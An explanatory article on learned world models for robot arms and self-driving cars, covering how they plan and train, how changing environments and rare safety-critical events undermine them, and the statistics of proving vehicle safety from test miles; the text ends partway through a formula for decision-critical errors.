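# Changing environments and rare safety-critical events in learned world models for robots and autonomous vehicles

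## Learned world models and the changes they face

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next if a robot or vehicle takes a given action. Engineers fit it to a training corpus of recordings from earlier operation, which include camera and joint-sensor data, the commands sent to the motors, and what happened next. A robot arm or self-driving car can use the predictions to choose its next move, and developers can use them to train or test other software without putting hardware at risk. But dangerous events are rare, so the training corpus may contain few or no examples of them. The world also keeps changing after the recording ends, as tyres wear, cities close lanes and lenses get dirty, so predictions that were once right may become wrong.

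Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the idea to an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a controller with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived it in 2018 with neural networks, and showed that a program could learn to act entirely inside simulations generated by the networks. Researchers have since used the term more loosely. Some mean only a learned transition function, which gives the next state for a state and an action, together with a predictor of reward, while others mean any general-purpose simulator. The narrower meaning matters most for safety, because a machine that acts on predictions must predict the consequences of its own actions correctly.

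### From camera image to prediction

Imagine a robot arm that has to carry a mug across a table, past a vase. At each time step t a camera delivers an image, the observation oₜ, and the controller sends a command aₜ, such as "move the gripper five centimetres to the right". One image leaves a lot out. It does not show how fast the mug is swinging, and for part of the way the mug may hide the vase. So a component called the encoder takes in the history of images and commands and compresses it into a latent state zₜ, a vector of numbers that summarises the situation. A predictor then takes the latent state and a candidate command and returns a probability distribution over what comes next:

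p(zₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, cₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

Here cₜ is a safety cost, say 1 if the vase breaks and 0 otherwise. The output is a distribution because the same nudge may tip the vase one time but not the next. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines world models this way and adds two outputs, a reward and a variable for events such as the end of the task. A particular model may omit some of these outputs.

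The latent state summarizes a robot's history and may omit parts of the physical state. Wang and colleagues point out that this summary can be sufficient for the task but not for safety. Two histories may have the same expected reward but differ in something that determines whether an action is safe. For example, when a robot moves a mug near a vase, whether the vase is empty or full of water does not affect where the mug ends up, but it does affect how easily the vase tips. If nothing in the training objective depends on that difference, the encoder may drop it.

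Training uses recorded runs, often with a person steering the arm by remote control. For each recorded step, the predictor receives the latent state and the operator's command. An optimisation routine adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the prediction error, the gap between the predicted next step and the recorded one. Nobody programs in friction or gravity, so whatever the model captures about vases comes from data. If no recorded run brushed against a vase, the model's output for a brush is extrapolation. The amount of data varies widely. The predictor of V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-control model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), was trained on about 62 hours of video of one type of table-top arm, including failures, and builds on a ready-made video encoder. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, totalling 15,022 hours of video.

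Moving the mug past the vase takes more than one five-centimetre step. To predict further ahead, the model takes its own prediction and the next command as input, and repeats this for as many steps as the task needs, producing a chain of predictions called a rollout. Errors accumulate along the rollout. If each step adds half a centimetre of error to the predicted distance between the mug and the vase, the prediction is off by five centimetres after ten steps, which may be the whole clearance. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) lists the coherence of long rollouts as one of the field's central difficulties.

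### Three uses and the main families

The usual way to plan with a world model is model predictive control. For V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA, the user supplies a photograph of the finished job (here, the mug on the right and the vase upright), and the encoder turns it into a goal vector g. The planner draws many random command sequences of length k, rolls each one out, and measures the distance ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − g‖ between the predicted end state and the goal. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones near them, and repeats this process several times. The arm executes the first command of the best sequence, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again. The distance depends only on the end of the rollout and includes no separate penalty for damage, so the vase is protected only to the extent that breaking it would move the predicted end state away from the goal.

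In a test similar to the vase example, Zholus and colleagues put a large appliance between a gripper and its target in a simulated kitchen, blocking the straight path. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters left the gripper stuck on the wrong side. The ability to go round the appliance appeared at about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training and levelled off at about 10²². Larger models showed it reliably only after training on ten-step rollouts instead of two-step ones. No model could push an object to a new place with less than about 10²² operations of training. The order in which these abilities appeared matters for the vase, because steering round a fixed obstacle is easier than predicting what happens to an object on contact. On a real arm, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place runs.

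Frequent replanning keeps small errors from piling up, but it is slow. RoboJEPA needs several seconds for a multi-step plan, even on several processors. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated pixels. All of these times are longer than the roughly 0.4 seconds a vase takes to fall from a table 80 centimetres high.

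World models can also train a policy, a program that maps the current state directly to an action. The best-known example is Dreamer, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) tested its third version on more than 150 tasks. Dreamer's latent state has a recurrent part, which carries information forward from step to step, and a random part, which the encoder computes partly from the current input. Starting from stored real experience, the model generates imagined rollouts of sixteen steps. A critic network estimates future reward, including reward beyond the sixteenth step, and an actor network learns to choose actions that increase it. In use, the actor picks each action without lookahead. The robot-hand system in *DexWAC* (2026) also improves its policy on rollouts that begin from real observations, without further interaction with the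 environment. *Dream to Remember* (2026) used an earlier Dreamer model on real robots, both to learn new tasks and to rehearse old ones.

For the mug and the vase, this means thousands of practice passes without any real breakage. However, as Wang and colleagues note, the finished policy keeps the model's biases even if it never uses the model again. If the model underestimates how far the mug swings, the policy learns to pass too close, and no new prediction corrects it at run time.

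The remaining use is testing, in which the world model stands in for the environment, a separate controller sends it commands, and testers count simulated failures, such as broken vases. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, adopted a video-generating model for driving simulation in 2026. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such a test depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether the simulated conditions cover the real ones. If the controller and the world model were trained on the same data, they may have the same gaps.

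Three families of world model come up most often:

- Latent state-space models, such as Dreamer, predict a compact state step by step. Dreamer also learns to reconstruct its inputs from that state, which keeps the state informative.
- Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, predict the encoder's representation of the next observation and never reconstruct the image. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) gives the parts as a state encoder, an action encoder and a predictor. Training needs a safeguard against collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and prediction becomes trivially accurate.
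- Video-generating models predict the images themselves. People can inspect the output, but a convincing picture may still have its physics wrong.

### When the process itself changes

In all three uses, developers rely on the robot operating under the same process that produced the training data. A distribution shift is any difference, whatever its cause, between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Non-stationarity is narrower. Let s be the true physical state of the scene, pₜ(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a, taken at time t, turns state s into state s′, and pₜ(o | s) the probability that state s produces observation o at time t. The environment is non-stationary if either probability depends on t.

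In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) present this notion alongside a stricter one from probability theory. A process is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of its values at any set of times stays the same when all those times are shifted by an equal amount. Few robots at work would meet this condition. The mug starts on the left and finishes on the right, so the distribution of its position differs from one second to the next, although nothing about the table or the arm has changed. A world model instead needs a constant rule for getting from one step to the next.

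*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) also lets other parts of the problem change over time, including the available actions and the reward. For robots and vehicles, the changes fall into five groups.

| What changes | Where it enters | Robot arm | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sensors record | Observation process | Evening light on the table | Mud on a camera lens |
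| How often situations occur | Starting situations, or the part of the transition process that brings situations about | More glassware on the table in December | Children at crossings in term time, storms in season |
| What actions do | Transition process | Worn gripper pads, a heavier mug | Ice, a heavy load, worn brakes |
| How other agents behave | Transition process, seen from the robot's side | A colleague who starts reaching across | Drivers who start cutting in |
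| Rules and layout | Cost, or parts of the scene that the model treats as fixed | A shelf in a new place | Road works, a temporary speed limit |

The grouping matters because each kind of change affects a different part of the model. Mud on the lens corrupts the encoder's input but doesn't change the physics of braking. On ice, the predictor may be wrong even if the encoder works perfectly. A change in how often conditions occur can make the average prediction worse even if the model predicts as well as before in each condition. Suppose a model's predictions fail 2% of the time in ordinary weather and 20% in storms. If storms go from 1% to 10% of driving hours, the overall failure rate rises from about 2.2% to 3.8%.

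Changes in other agents and in layout are harder to classify. When a driver starts reacting differently, the transition process changes for a car whose model treats other drivers as part of the environment. In a description that covers all the drivers jointly, the same event is a change in one driver's policy, and Wibowo and colleagues accept that the classification depends on the point of view. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) singles out layout changes such as relocated furniture, where no sensor records the move and the robot encounters only the result. A car encounters overnight road works in the same way.

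Changes also follow different patterns over time. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models gradual change with a hidden parameter ωₜ that governs the transition process and drifts, for example along a noisy sine wave. The same notation can describe other patterns. If someone swaps the gripper, ωₜ jumps to a new value at a changepoint and stays there. If the gripper's pads wear, ωₜ changes slowly. With day and night or the seasons, ωₜ returns to earlier values. Real cases mix these patterns. For example, dust collects on a lens over weeks, is wiped off in a second, and then builds up again.

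The total amount of change does not distinguish these patterns. A common measure, the variation budget, sums the step-to-step changes in the transition and reward processes. A gripper that loses half its grip overnight can have the same budget as one that loses it in a hundred small steps in the same direction. Run and Ding argue that the two cases need different treatment. After an abrupt change, earlier evidence should quickly lose influence, whereas under drift, recent evidence should be smoothed. If conditions recur, old evidence is worth keeping. They also consider how visible the change is. A road authority may announce a lane closure in advance, but a car usually has to infer ice from the way it slides.

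### Cases that look like change

Suppose the arm moves to a kitchen whose table is more slippery than most tables in the training corpus. From the first minute, the mug slides further than predicted. The table's friction is constant, but a single image does not show it, so the error looks like a change in the world. Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeMémoire* why training on many different tables does not solve the problem. A model that minimises squared error learns the average of the outcomes it cannot tell apart. If the mug slides 2 centimetres on half the tables and 8 centimetres on the other half, the best single prediction is 5 centimetres, which is wrong on every table.

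Pinon and colleagues address this by adding a memory. The system stores each action with its outcome, keeps these records across attempts, and computes from them a short code that describes the current world for the predictor. The model's weights don't change. On PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, success under physical conditions outside the training range rose from 50% to 72%. A version that could use only records from the current attempt achieved less than half of this gain, so evidence about constant conditions remains useful as it accumulates. Accumulating records could hurt predictions if the conditions changed, however, because the system treats the memory as an unordered set, on the assumption that the physics stays fixed while the robot remains in one world. If someone spilled water on the table halfway through the day, the code would combine records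 from the dry table and the wet one.

A log of prediction errors helps distinguish a hidden constant from a change, since a constant produces errors from the start and a change produces them only after it occurs. But a hidden constant can look like a change if it has no effect at first. An unusually heavy pot causes no errors until the arm first lifts it, and then they begin as suddenly as if the pot had just become heavier.

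A change in the robot's own policy can raise prediction errors even when the environment stays the same. If developers retrain the controller and it now carries the mug faster and closer to the vase, errors rise because the corpus contains few fast, close passes, although the table, mug and vase behave as before. Wibowo and colleagues do not call this a distributional shift, because they reserve the term for a change in the process that generates the data. Broader usage does count it as one, but under either definition it is not non-stationarity. Planning can aggravate the problem, because a search over many actions tends to favour those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A simple check is to run the old controller again for an afternoon. If the errors fall back to their old level, the new policy is the more likely cause. The check is less conclusive on a public road, because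 other drivers may have adapted to the new driving style, which would be a real change in the environment.

The event may also be a rare one that had not happened before. For example, one leg of the table is loose and gives way in one pass out of several thousand. When it does, the prediction error is huge and nothing in the corpus resembles the event, so it looks like a changepoint. But the leg was just as likely to give way on earlier passes, and the rarer such an event is, the longer a corpus must usually be to contain it. Engineers who mistake a rare event for a change will discount old recordings that are still valid, and if they mistake a real change for a rare event, they will keep trusting recordings that are out of date. The event alone is not enough to tell which occurred, but later passes can help. A run of passes that go as predicted fits a rare event better than a lasting change.

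The opposite mistake is to miss a real change because the observations look the same. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera's image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so someone who checked only the frequency of the images would miss the change. Once the agent moves, the image can shift in the wrong direction and reveal it.

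### Stationary with respect to what

Wibowo and colleagues also consider obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. They don't count this movement as a shift because the rule stays the same, whereas a switch to random or two-cell moves would be one. This classification depends on the state including the obstacles. If the state contained only the robot's position, the same move from the same cell would end in a collision at some times but not at others, and the environment would appear to change.

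The slippery table makes the point in general form. Let ω be wet or dry, and let people spill and wipe at steady rates, which a fixed transition probability q(ω′ | ω) describes. An engineer who takes the state to be the positions of mug and vase finds a transition process p(s′ | s, a, ωₜ) that switches with every spill. An engineer who adds ω to the state finds

p(s′, ω′ | s, ω, a) = p(s′ | s, a, ω) · q(ω′ | ω)

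with no t anywhere. Both are describing the same table and the same spills. For the first engineer the world is non-stationary, and for the second it is a stationary world with a variable that the robot has to infer.

Adding time to the state makes any process stationary, because the time-dependent rule pₜ(s′ | s, a) becomes a fixed rule for getting from (s, t) to (s′, t + 1). This doesn't help a robot, since each value of t occurs only once and the training corpus contains no data from the future. An added variable is useful only if the robot can work out its current value from its sensors or another source, and if the corpus covers that value. Time of day and whether a surface is wet meet both conditions, and season does after a year or two of recording. Wear accumulates, so a gripper's own records never cover the state it will be in next month, though records from older grippers of the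 same type might. For a traffic rule that takes effect tomorrow, there may be no relevant records from any car.

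## Rare safety-critical events and how much data they demand

A robot can lack data on an event simply because the event is rare, even if the robot's environment never changes. Engineers often call such events edge cases or corner cases, but participants in a European expert workshop complained that different communities defined these terms differently, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021). Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between low frequency, high severity, novelty and difficulty.

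An event is low-frequency if it rarely occurs per mile or hour of operation. A vintage car might appear once in 100,000 miles, but a corpus of 100 million miles would contain about a thousand of them, and a robotaxi can treat one like any other slow car. Severity is the harm that follows if the system handles the event wrongly. Red lights are high-severity events because driving through one can kill someone, but they are so common in city driving that every urban corpus contains many, and they are usually easy to recognise.

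Novelty means absence from the training data, so it depends on what engineers recorded as well as on what happens on the road. If they recorded only in summer, bare trees are novel to the model, even though they are common in winter and harmless. Philip Koopman defines an "edge case" by novelty, as anything the training data lack or under-represent, however common it is on the street (*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* mentions heavy parkas in summer). Difficulty is the chance that the system gets an event wrong even after training on many examples. When two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, it is hard to predict which will go first, but this happens daily and a wrong guess usually causes a delay of only a few seconds.

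An elephant on the road is rare, novel and dangerous to hit, but it may be easy to handle because the car only has to stop for a very large obstacle. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) points out that even a light haze, which people barely notice, can make a car's perception fail. One workshop participant concluded that databases of human accidents are a limited guide to what will be critical for an automated vehicle.

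A rare safety-critical event is infrequent and severe, but not necessarily novel or difficult. Ordinary training handles such events poorly because it rewards a world model for predicting what usually happens. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a left turn across traffic where something blocks the view of the crossing. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one turn out of 10,000. A model that always predicts an empty crossing is right 99.99% of the time, but a planner that relies on it will accelerate even when the pedestrian steps out.

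Often each element of a scene is common and only the combination is rare. Koopman, Kane and Black describe an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. If each occurred independently in 1% of miles, all four would coincide in one mile out of 100 million. They probably coincide more often than that, because ice and low sun both come with winter. A combination can also change what its parts mean. Koopman compares a pedestrian leaning on a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a portable one. The car can proceed after stopping at the fixed sign, but at the portable one it must wait until the worker turns the sign. A corpus with thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs may still contain no example of a road worker holding a stop sign.

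### How many clean miles

Let r be the rate of an event per mile, and suppose that events are independent. The chance of a mile without the event is 1 − r, so the chance of n such miles in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−rn) when r is small. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system with rate r would achieve it only 5% of the time:

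exp(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

For a robot arm, this can be manageable. Showing that it breaks the vase less than once in 1,000 passes takes about 3,000 passes without a breakage, or 50 hours at one pass a minute. Road deaths are far rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in the US in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

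A car as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving the required distance without a death, and even a car ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that it is 20% better than human drivers. They repeated the calculations for more common outcomes.

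| Miles needed (95% confidence) | Deaths, 1.09 per 100 million miles | Reported injuries, 77 | Reported crashes, 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate this rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

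Comparing a fleet with human drivers takes so much more driving because the tester has to detect a difference that is only a fraction of the fatality rate. In 11.3 billion miles, the expected number of deaths is about 124 with human drivers and 99 with a fleet that is 20% safer. A count that averages 99 has a standard deviation of about √99, or 10, so the gap of 25 deaths is about 2.5 standard deviations, just enough for the stated confidence. In a tenth of the distance, the expected gap would be 2.5 deaths and the standard deviation about 3, so random variation could easily hide the difference. Kalra and Paddock's figure for a fleet only 5% safer than human drivers is 215 billion miles.

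The 11-billion-mile figure assumes that the human rate is known exactly. If a developer compares two versions of its own software, both counts vary by chance. Adding the second variance to the same formula raises the requirement to about 25 billion miles for each version.

Kalra and Paddock were asking about proof before release, but miles accumulate quickly once a fleet is large. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) notes that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* reports a US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. At that rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record with no deaths would be right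 at the 95% confidence threshold.

Differences in more frequent outcomes can be detected much sooner, especially when the differences are large. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark across five metropolitan areas. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough to show a statistically significant 86% reduction, according to Waymo (2026), though human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. These are strong results for injuries and crashes, but they don't by themselves establish a lower death rate.

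The assumption of independence can also fail. Several people can die in one crash, and Driverless Future criticised the RAND calculation for counting deaths instead of fatal crashes. Using its figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, the correction raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 300 million. A more serious problem is that all cars in a fleet share the same software defects. Koopman, Kane and Black list triggers that can affect many cars at once, including blizzards, clock changes and Halloween costumes. A thousand cars that each drive 275,000 miles in dry weather total 275 million miles but provide no evidence about snow. Koopman (2025) observes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that software updates and changing roads can also invalidate evidence from earlier miles.

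### The curse of rarity

Learning from rare events is harder than counting them, which is all that testers have to do. Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* why learning is hard even when the corpus contains some examples. At each training step, the optimisation routine draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that would improve the model on that example. It then adjusts the parameters using the average gradient. If almost none of the examples contain the event, the average carries little information about it and a lot of noise from everything else.

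Suppose a parameter matters only in emergencies, and one frame in 1,000 shows an emergency. Each emergency frame pushes the parameter by +1, which is the right direction. Ordinary frames contain no useful information about the parameter, but chance variation in traffic makes each one push it by +1 or −1 at random. The true average push is 0.001. In a batch of 1,000 frames, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, which is 32 times the signal, so the parameter moves the wrong way in nearly half of all training steps. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would take a batch of a million frames. If the training routine could set the ordinary frames' pushes to zero, 1,000 frames would be enough.

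Liu and Feng prove a general version. Let p be the share of critical examples. If the gradients of the ordinary examples average out to zero, and squared gradients are equally large on average in both groups, then an estimate that uses all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of one that counts only the critical examples. In the example above, 1/p is 1,000. The number of frames needed grows faster, as 1/p², so the batch would grow from a million frames in that example to a trillion if only one frame in a million showed an emergency. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, derive the same 1/p² growth for a small neural network trained on artificial data.

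How much this affects a world model in practice depends on how well the theorem's conditions hold. Liu and Feng expect the equal-size condition to hold best at the start of training, when the parameters are random. But the model still has ordinary traffic to learn then, so the ordinary gradients don't average to zero. Later, when it predicts ordinary traffic well, its largest errors will often be on emergencies, and under a squared-error objective larger errors produce larger gradients. If each emergency frame in the example pushed by +10, about 11,000 frames would suffice instead of a million. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold strictly, and the basic difficulty remains, but the factor of 1/p can greatly overstate it.

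Discarding ordinary frames does not easily solve the problem, because someone must first decide which frames are critical, and a world model still needs the ordinary ones to predict ordinary driving. Developers can give rare classes more weight, but according to Liu and Feng, the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one. The shortage also worsens as a fleet becomes safer, because it records fewer dangerous events.

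### Many causes, each very rare

Liu and Feng argue that the shape of the probability distribution is not essential to the curse of rarity, since a single kind of event can be rare enough to cause it. The shape does affect how much safer a system becomes when its developers fix the failures they find. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two systems that each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The surprises have 100 possible causes in one system and 100,000 in the other, all equally frequent within each system. The table adds a system with 10 causes and assumes that engineers remove each cause the first time it appears and introduce no new faults.

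| Number of causes | Miles between failures from any one cause | Causes found in 1 billion test miles | Miles between failures after the fixes | Test miles needed to halve the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million | All, almost certainly | No failures left | 7 million |
| 100 | 100 million | All, almost certainly | Almost certainly no failures left | 69 million |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | About 1% | 1.01 million | 69 billion |

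A billion miles of testing is more than enough if failures have 10 causes, but if they have 100,000, engineers find and fix about 1,000 separate faults and the average distance between failures rises by 1%. According to the heavy-tail argument, repeated testing and fixing may never make a vehicle acceptably safe when much of the risk comes from very many causes that are each rare. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a vehicle must also detect when it encounters something unexpected and remain safe while uncertain. The table is optimistic in assuming that engineers can fix every fault they find, since retraining doesn't always work.

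We should expect so many causes partly because conditions can combine. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations, and *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that fixing the problem in one combination does nothing for the others. In Tech Brew (2026), an interviewee named Carlson compared the strange things that can coincide at an intersection to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill the blanks in a story with random words.

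A heavier tail also slows learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua constructed data in which the frequency of the i-th most common rare case is proportional to i^(−β), so a smaller β means a heavier tail. With a standard training method, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data when β = 2 and about 1,000 times as much when β = 1.25. Because the data are constructed, the result doesn't establish what β is for real traffic. Both researchers also work at Mobileye, which promotes its own way around the problem.

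Real tails may be lighter than the one in the 100,000-cause example. Koopman's slide put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and *What's Hard About Long Tails?* acknowledges that a real tail must end somewhere, though for driving the end could lie far beyond any practical test distance. A stronger objection is that 100,000 situations need not require 100,000 fixes. A car that slows down for any large object it can't identify has one response for elephants, sofas and hay bales. Koopman describes slowing down for a person at the roadside and a dog standing oddly on its hind legs in the road, without knowing why the scene looked wrong, and only then working out that the dog was straining against a leash too thin to see. Olson, another Tech Brew interviewee, argues that a system that reasons about how people behave needs far less data than one that memorises. Koopman doubts that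 machine learning has this kind of common sense, and warns that it tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

Waymo's injury record is evidence against the most pessimistic reading, since a system with a very heavy tail of injury-causing faults would be unlikely to achieve an 82% reduction. But the record doesn't establish the shape of the tail, because the rarest faults may matter most for deaths, and because remote staff help robotaxis with some situations the software can't resolve. Koopman accepts that developers only have to catch enough causes to make the remaining risk tolerable, but considers it an open question whether they can, and thinks success is "easily a decade away".

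Records of repeated failures would help to show whether a system's failures have a few common causes or many rare ones. In a billion miles, each of Koopman's two systems would fail about 1,000 times if nobody fixed anything. About 900 of those failures would repeat an earlier cause in the system with 100 causes, compared with only about five in the system with 100,000. Developers fix faults as they go, so they would have to run the original software on later recordings to see which failures it would have repeated. They would also have to decide what counts as one cause, for example whether to group a pedestrian dressed as a ghost with one dressed as a dinosaur.

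A more direct test avoids that decision. Engineers could pick 500 of the 1,000 failures at random, fix the software using only those, and replay the rest in simulation. More than 99% of the remaining failures should disappear if there are 100 equally frequent causes, but only about 0.5% if there are 100,000 unrelated ones. Failures with different causes will also disappear if the same fix works for them, which is what matters for safety. Engineers should repeat the test with failures from another city or season because, as Koopman, Kane and Black note, the edge cases left after development depend on where and when the developers tested. They should also report severe failures separately, since a fix that prevents hundreds of minor scrapes may leave the few causes of fatal crashes untouched.

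## Why a fixed training corpus misses failures

A developer who worries about rare or changing conditions can record more data and train the model again. The argument that no fixed training corpus will ever be enough rests on four premises:

1. A finite corpus leaves some kinds of event unseen.
2. Careful drivers and operators collect most of the data, so the outcomes of dangerous actions are missing even from familiar scenes.
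3. Training minimises average error, so a model can score well and still be wrong about the few transitions that matter for safety.
4. The world changes after the recording ends.

If these premises hold, a world model fitted once will be wrong about some dangerous situations, and its accuracy on recorded data won't show which ones. The premises call for different remedies. Collecting more driving data, for example, helps with unseen events but does little for actions that no sensible driver takes.

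### Estimating what a corpus has never seen

It may seem impossible to measure what a corpus lacks by looking at the corpus, but there is a simple way to do it. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Sort n observations into kinds, and let N₁ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of an unseen kind is

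N₁ / n

This works because an observation removed from the corpus is new to the remaining ones only if its kind appeared exactly once. Removing each of the n observations in turn gives N₁ such cases, so N₁/n is how often an observation would have been new to a corpus of nearly the same size.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters, such as loose animals and fallen loads, and 300 of them are the only example of their kind. The estimated chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is 300/10,000, or 3%. If each car has an unusual encounter every 1,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 33,000 miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a day would at first meet about 30 new kinds a day.

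The estimate also helps distinguish a heavy tail from a light one. Without fixes, each of Koopman's two systems would have about 1,000 failures in a billion miles. In the system with 100,000 causes, about 990 of those failures would have a cause that appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 99%. In the system with 100 causes, each cause would appear about ten times, and the estimate would be close to zero.

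The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of event. If engineers file every lane closure under "road works", that kind appears thousands of times and adds nothing to N₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once. If they separate closures by signs, cone spacing, lighting and traffic, almost every closure is unique, and the estimated chance that the next one will be a new kind approaches 100%. The most useful grouping would combine closures that the car handles in the same way, but engineers may not know which those are until the car mishandles one.

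The estimate also doesn't measure danger, because many unseen kinds are harmless. Engineers could count only severe encounters, but those are few. If 12 of 40 severe encounters were each the only one of their kind, the estimate would be 30%, and it could easily be off by 10 or 20 percentage points.

### Outcomes that careful people never record

A world model has to predict what each possible action would do, including actions that the recorded drivers avoided. Let n be the number of times they met a situation s, and let β(a | s) be the probability that they chose action a in it. The corpus then contains n · β(a | s) examples of that action on average. If drivers approach deep floodwater 10,000 times and drive in once per 50,000 approaches, the expected number of examples is 0.2. The corpus then has 10,000 records of drivers approaching floodwater but probably none that show what happens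 to a car that keeps going. If drivers never take an action, recording them for longer adds no examples of it.

Recorded drives can also mislead a model. In nearly every recorded approach to deep water, the car stays dry because the driver stops or turns round. A model that gives too little weight to the driver's steering and braking may therefore predict that deep water is harmless. It may also extrapolate from shallow puddles, which cars cross safely at low speed. A planner that favours optimistic predictions may then choose to drive into deep water.

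Training data for robot arms has a similar gap. In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain that demonstrations are expensive because experts produce them, either by remote control or by guiding the arm by hand. An expert demonstrating how to carry a mug has little reason to knock over a vase. The training data for V-JEPA 2-AC did include failures, which helps, but an operator's failures are mostly errors such as fumbled grasps and may not resemble the mistakes of a planner that tries thousands of command sequences.

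This premise is weaker for robots whose failures are inexpensive. A laboratory can buy a box of vases and let a robot arm break them. A carmaker can flood a test track, and a fleet's cameras sometimes record other drivers' mistakes. But a video of another car stalling in a flood doesn't include that driver's pedal commands or the car's wheel-sensor readings, so developers must still work out what the same water would do to their own vehicle.

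### A good average and a wrong decision

Even if the corpus contains the right transitions, training may not give them enough weight. Engineers usually train a model to predict the next step accurately but use it to control a machine, a problem that Lambert, Amos and colleagues called objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In simulated control tasks, they found that better predictive accuracy did not reliably go with better control. They also altered the parameters of a model that could balance a pole on a moving cart so that control became much worse while predictions on the recorded data remained about as accurate.

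A world model can have a low average error and still cause collisions. Suppose two models predict the gap between a car and a row of cones, and the planner always leaves a predicted gap of 50 centimetres. The first model is always wrong by 20 centimetres, so the car never hits the cones. The second is wrong by 1 centimetre in 99% of cases and overestimates the gap by a metre in the other 1%, perhaps on ice. Its average error is only about 2 centimetres, but the car hits the cones in that 1% of cases.

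| | Always wrong by 20 cm | Usually wrong by 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 20 cm | 2 cm |
| Average squared error | 400 cm² | 101 cm² |
| Share of passes in which the car hits a cone | 0% | 1% |

The second model is more accurate on both measures, but it hits a cone once in every 100 passes. The training objective therefore gives the worse model a better score. This problem is separate from the curse of rarity, which makes learning from rare examples slow and noisy.

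Wang and colleagues propose to look for decision-critical errors. An error is decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant result of planning, such as which plans are feasible, which of the safest candidates ranks first, or the smallest predicted safety margin. For a model M, let G(M, z, A) list these results for a latent state z and a set of candidate plans A. To compare M with a reference model M*, a tester computes

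DCE(M*, M) = 1 if G(M*, z, A) ≠ G(M, z, A), and 0 otherwise

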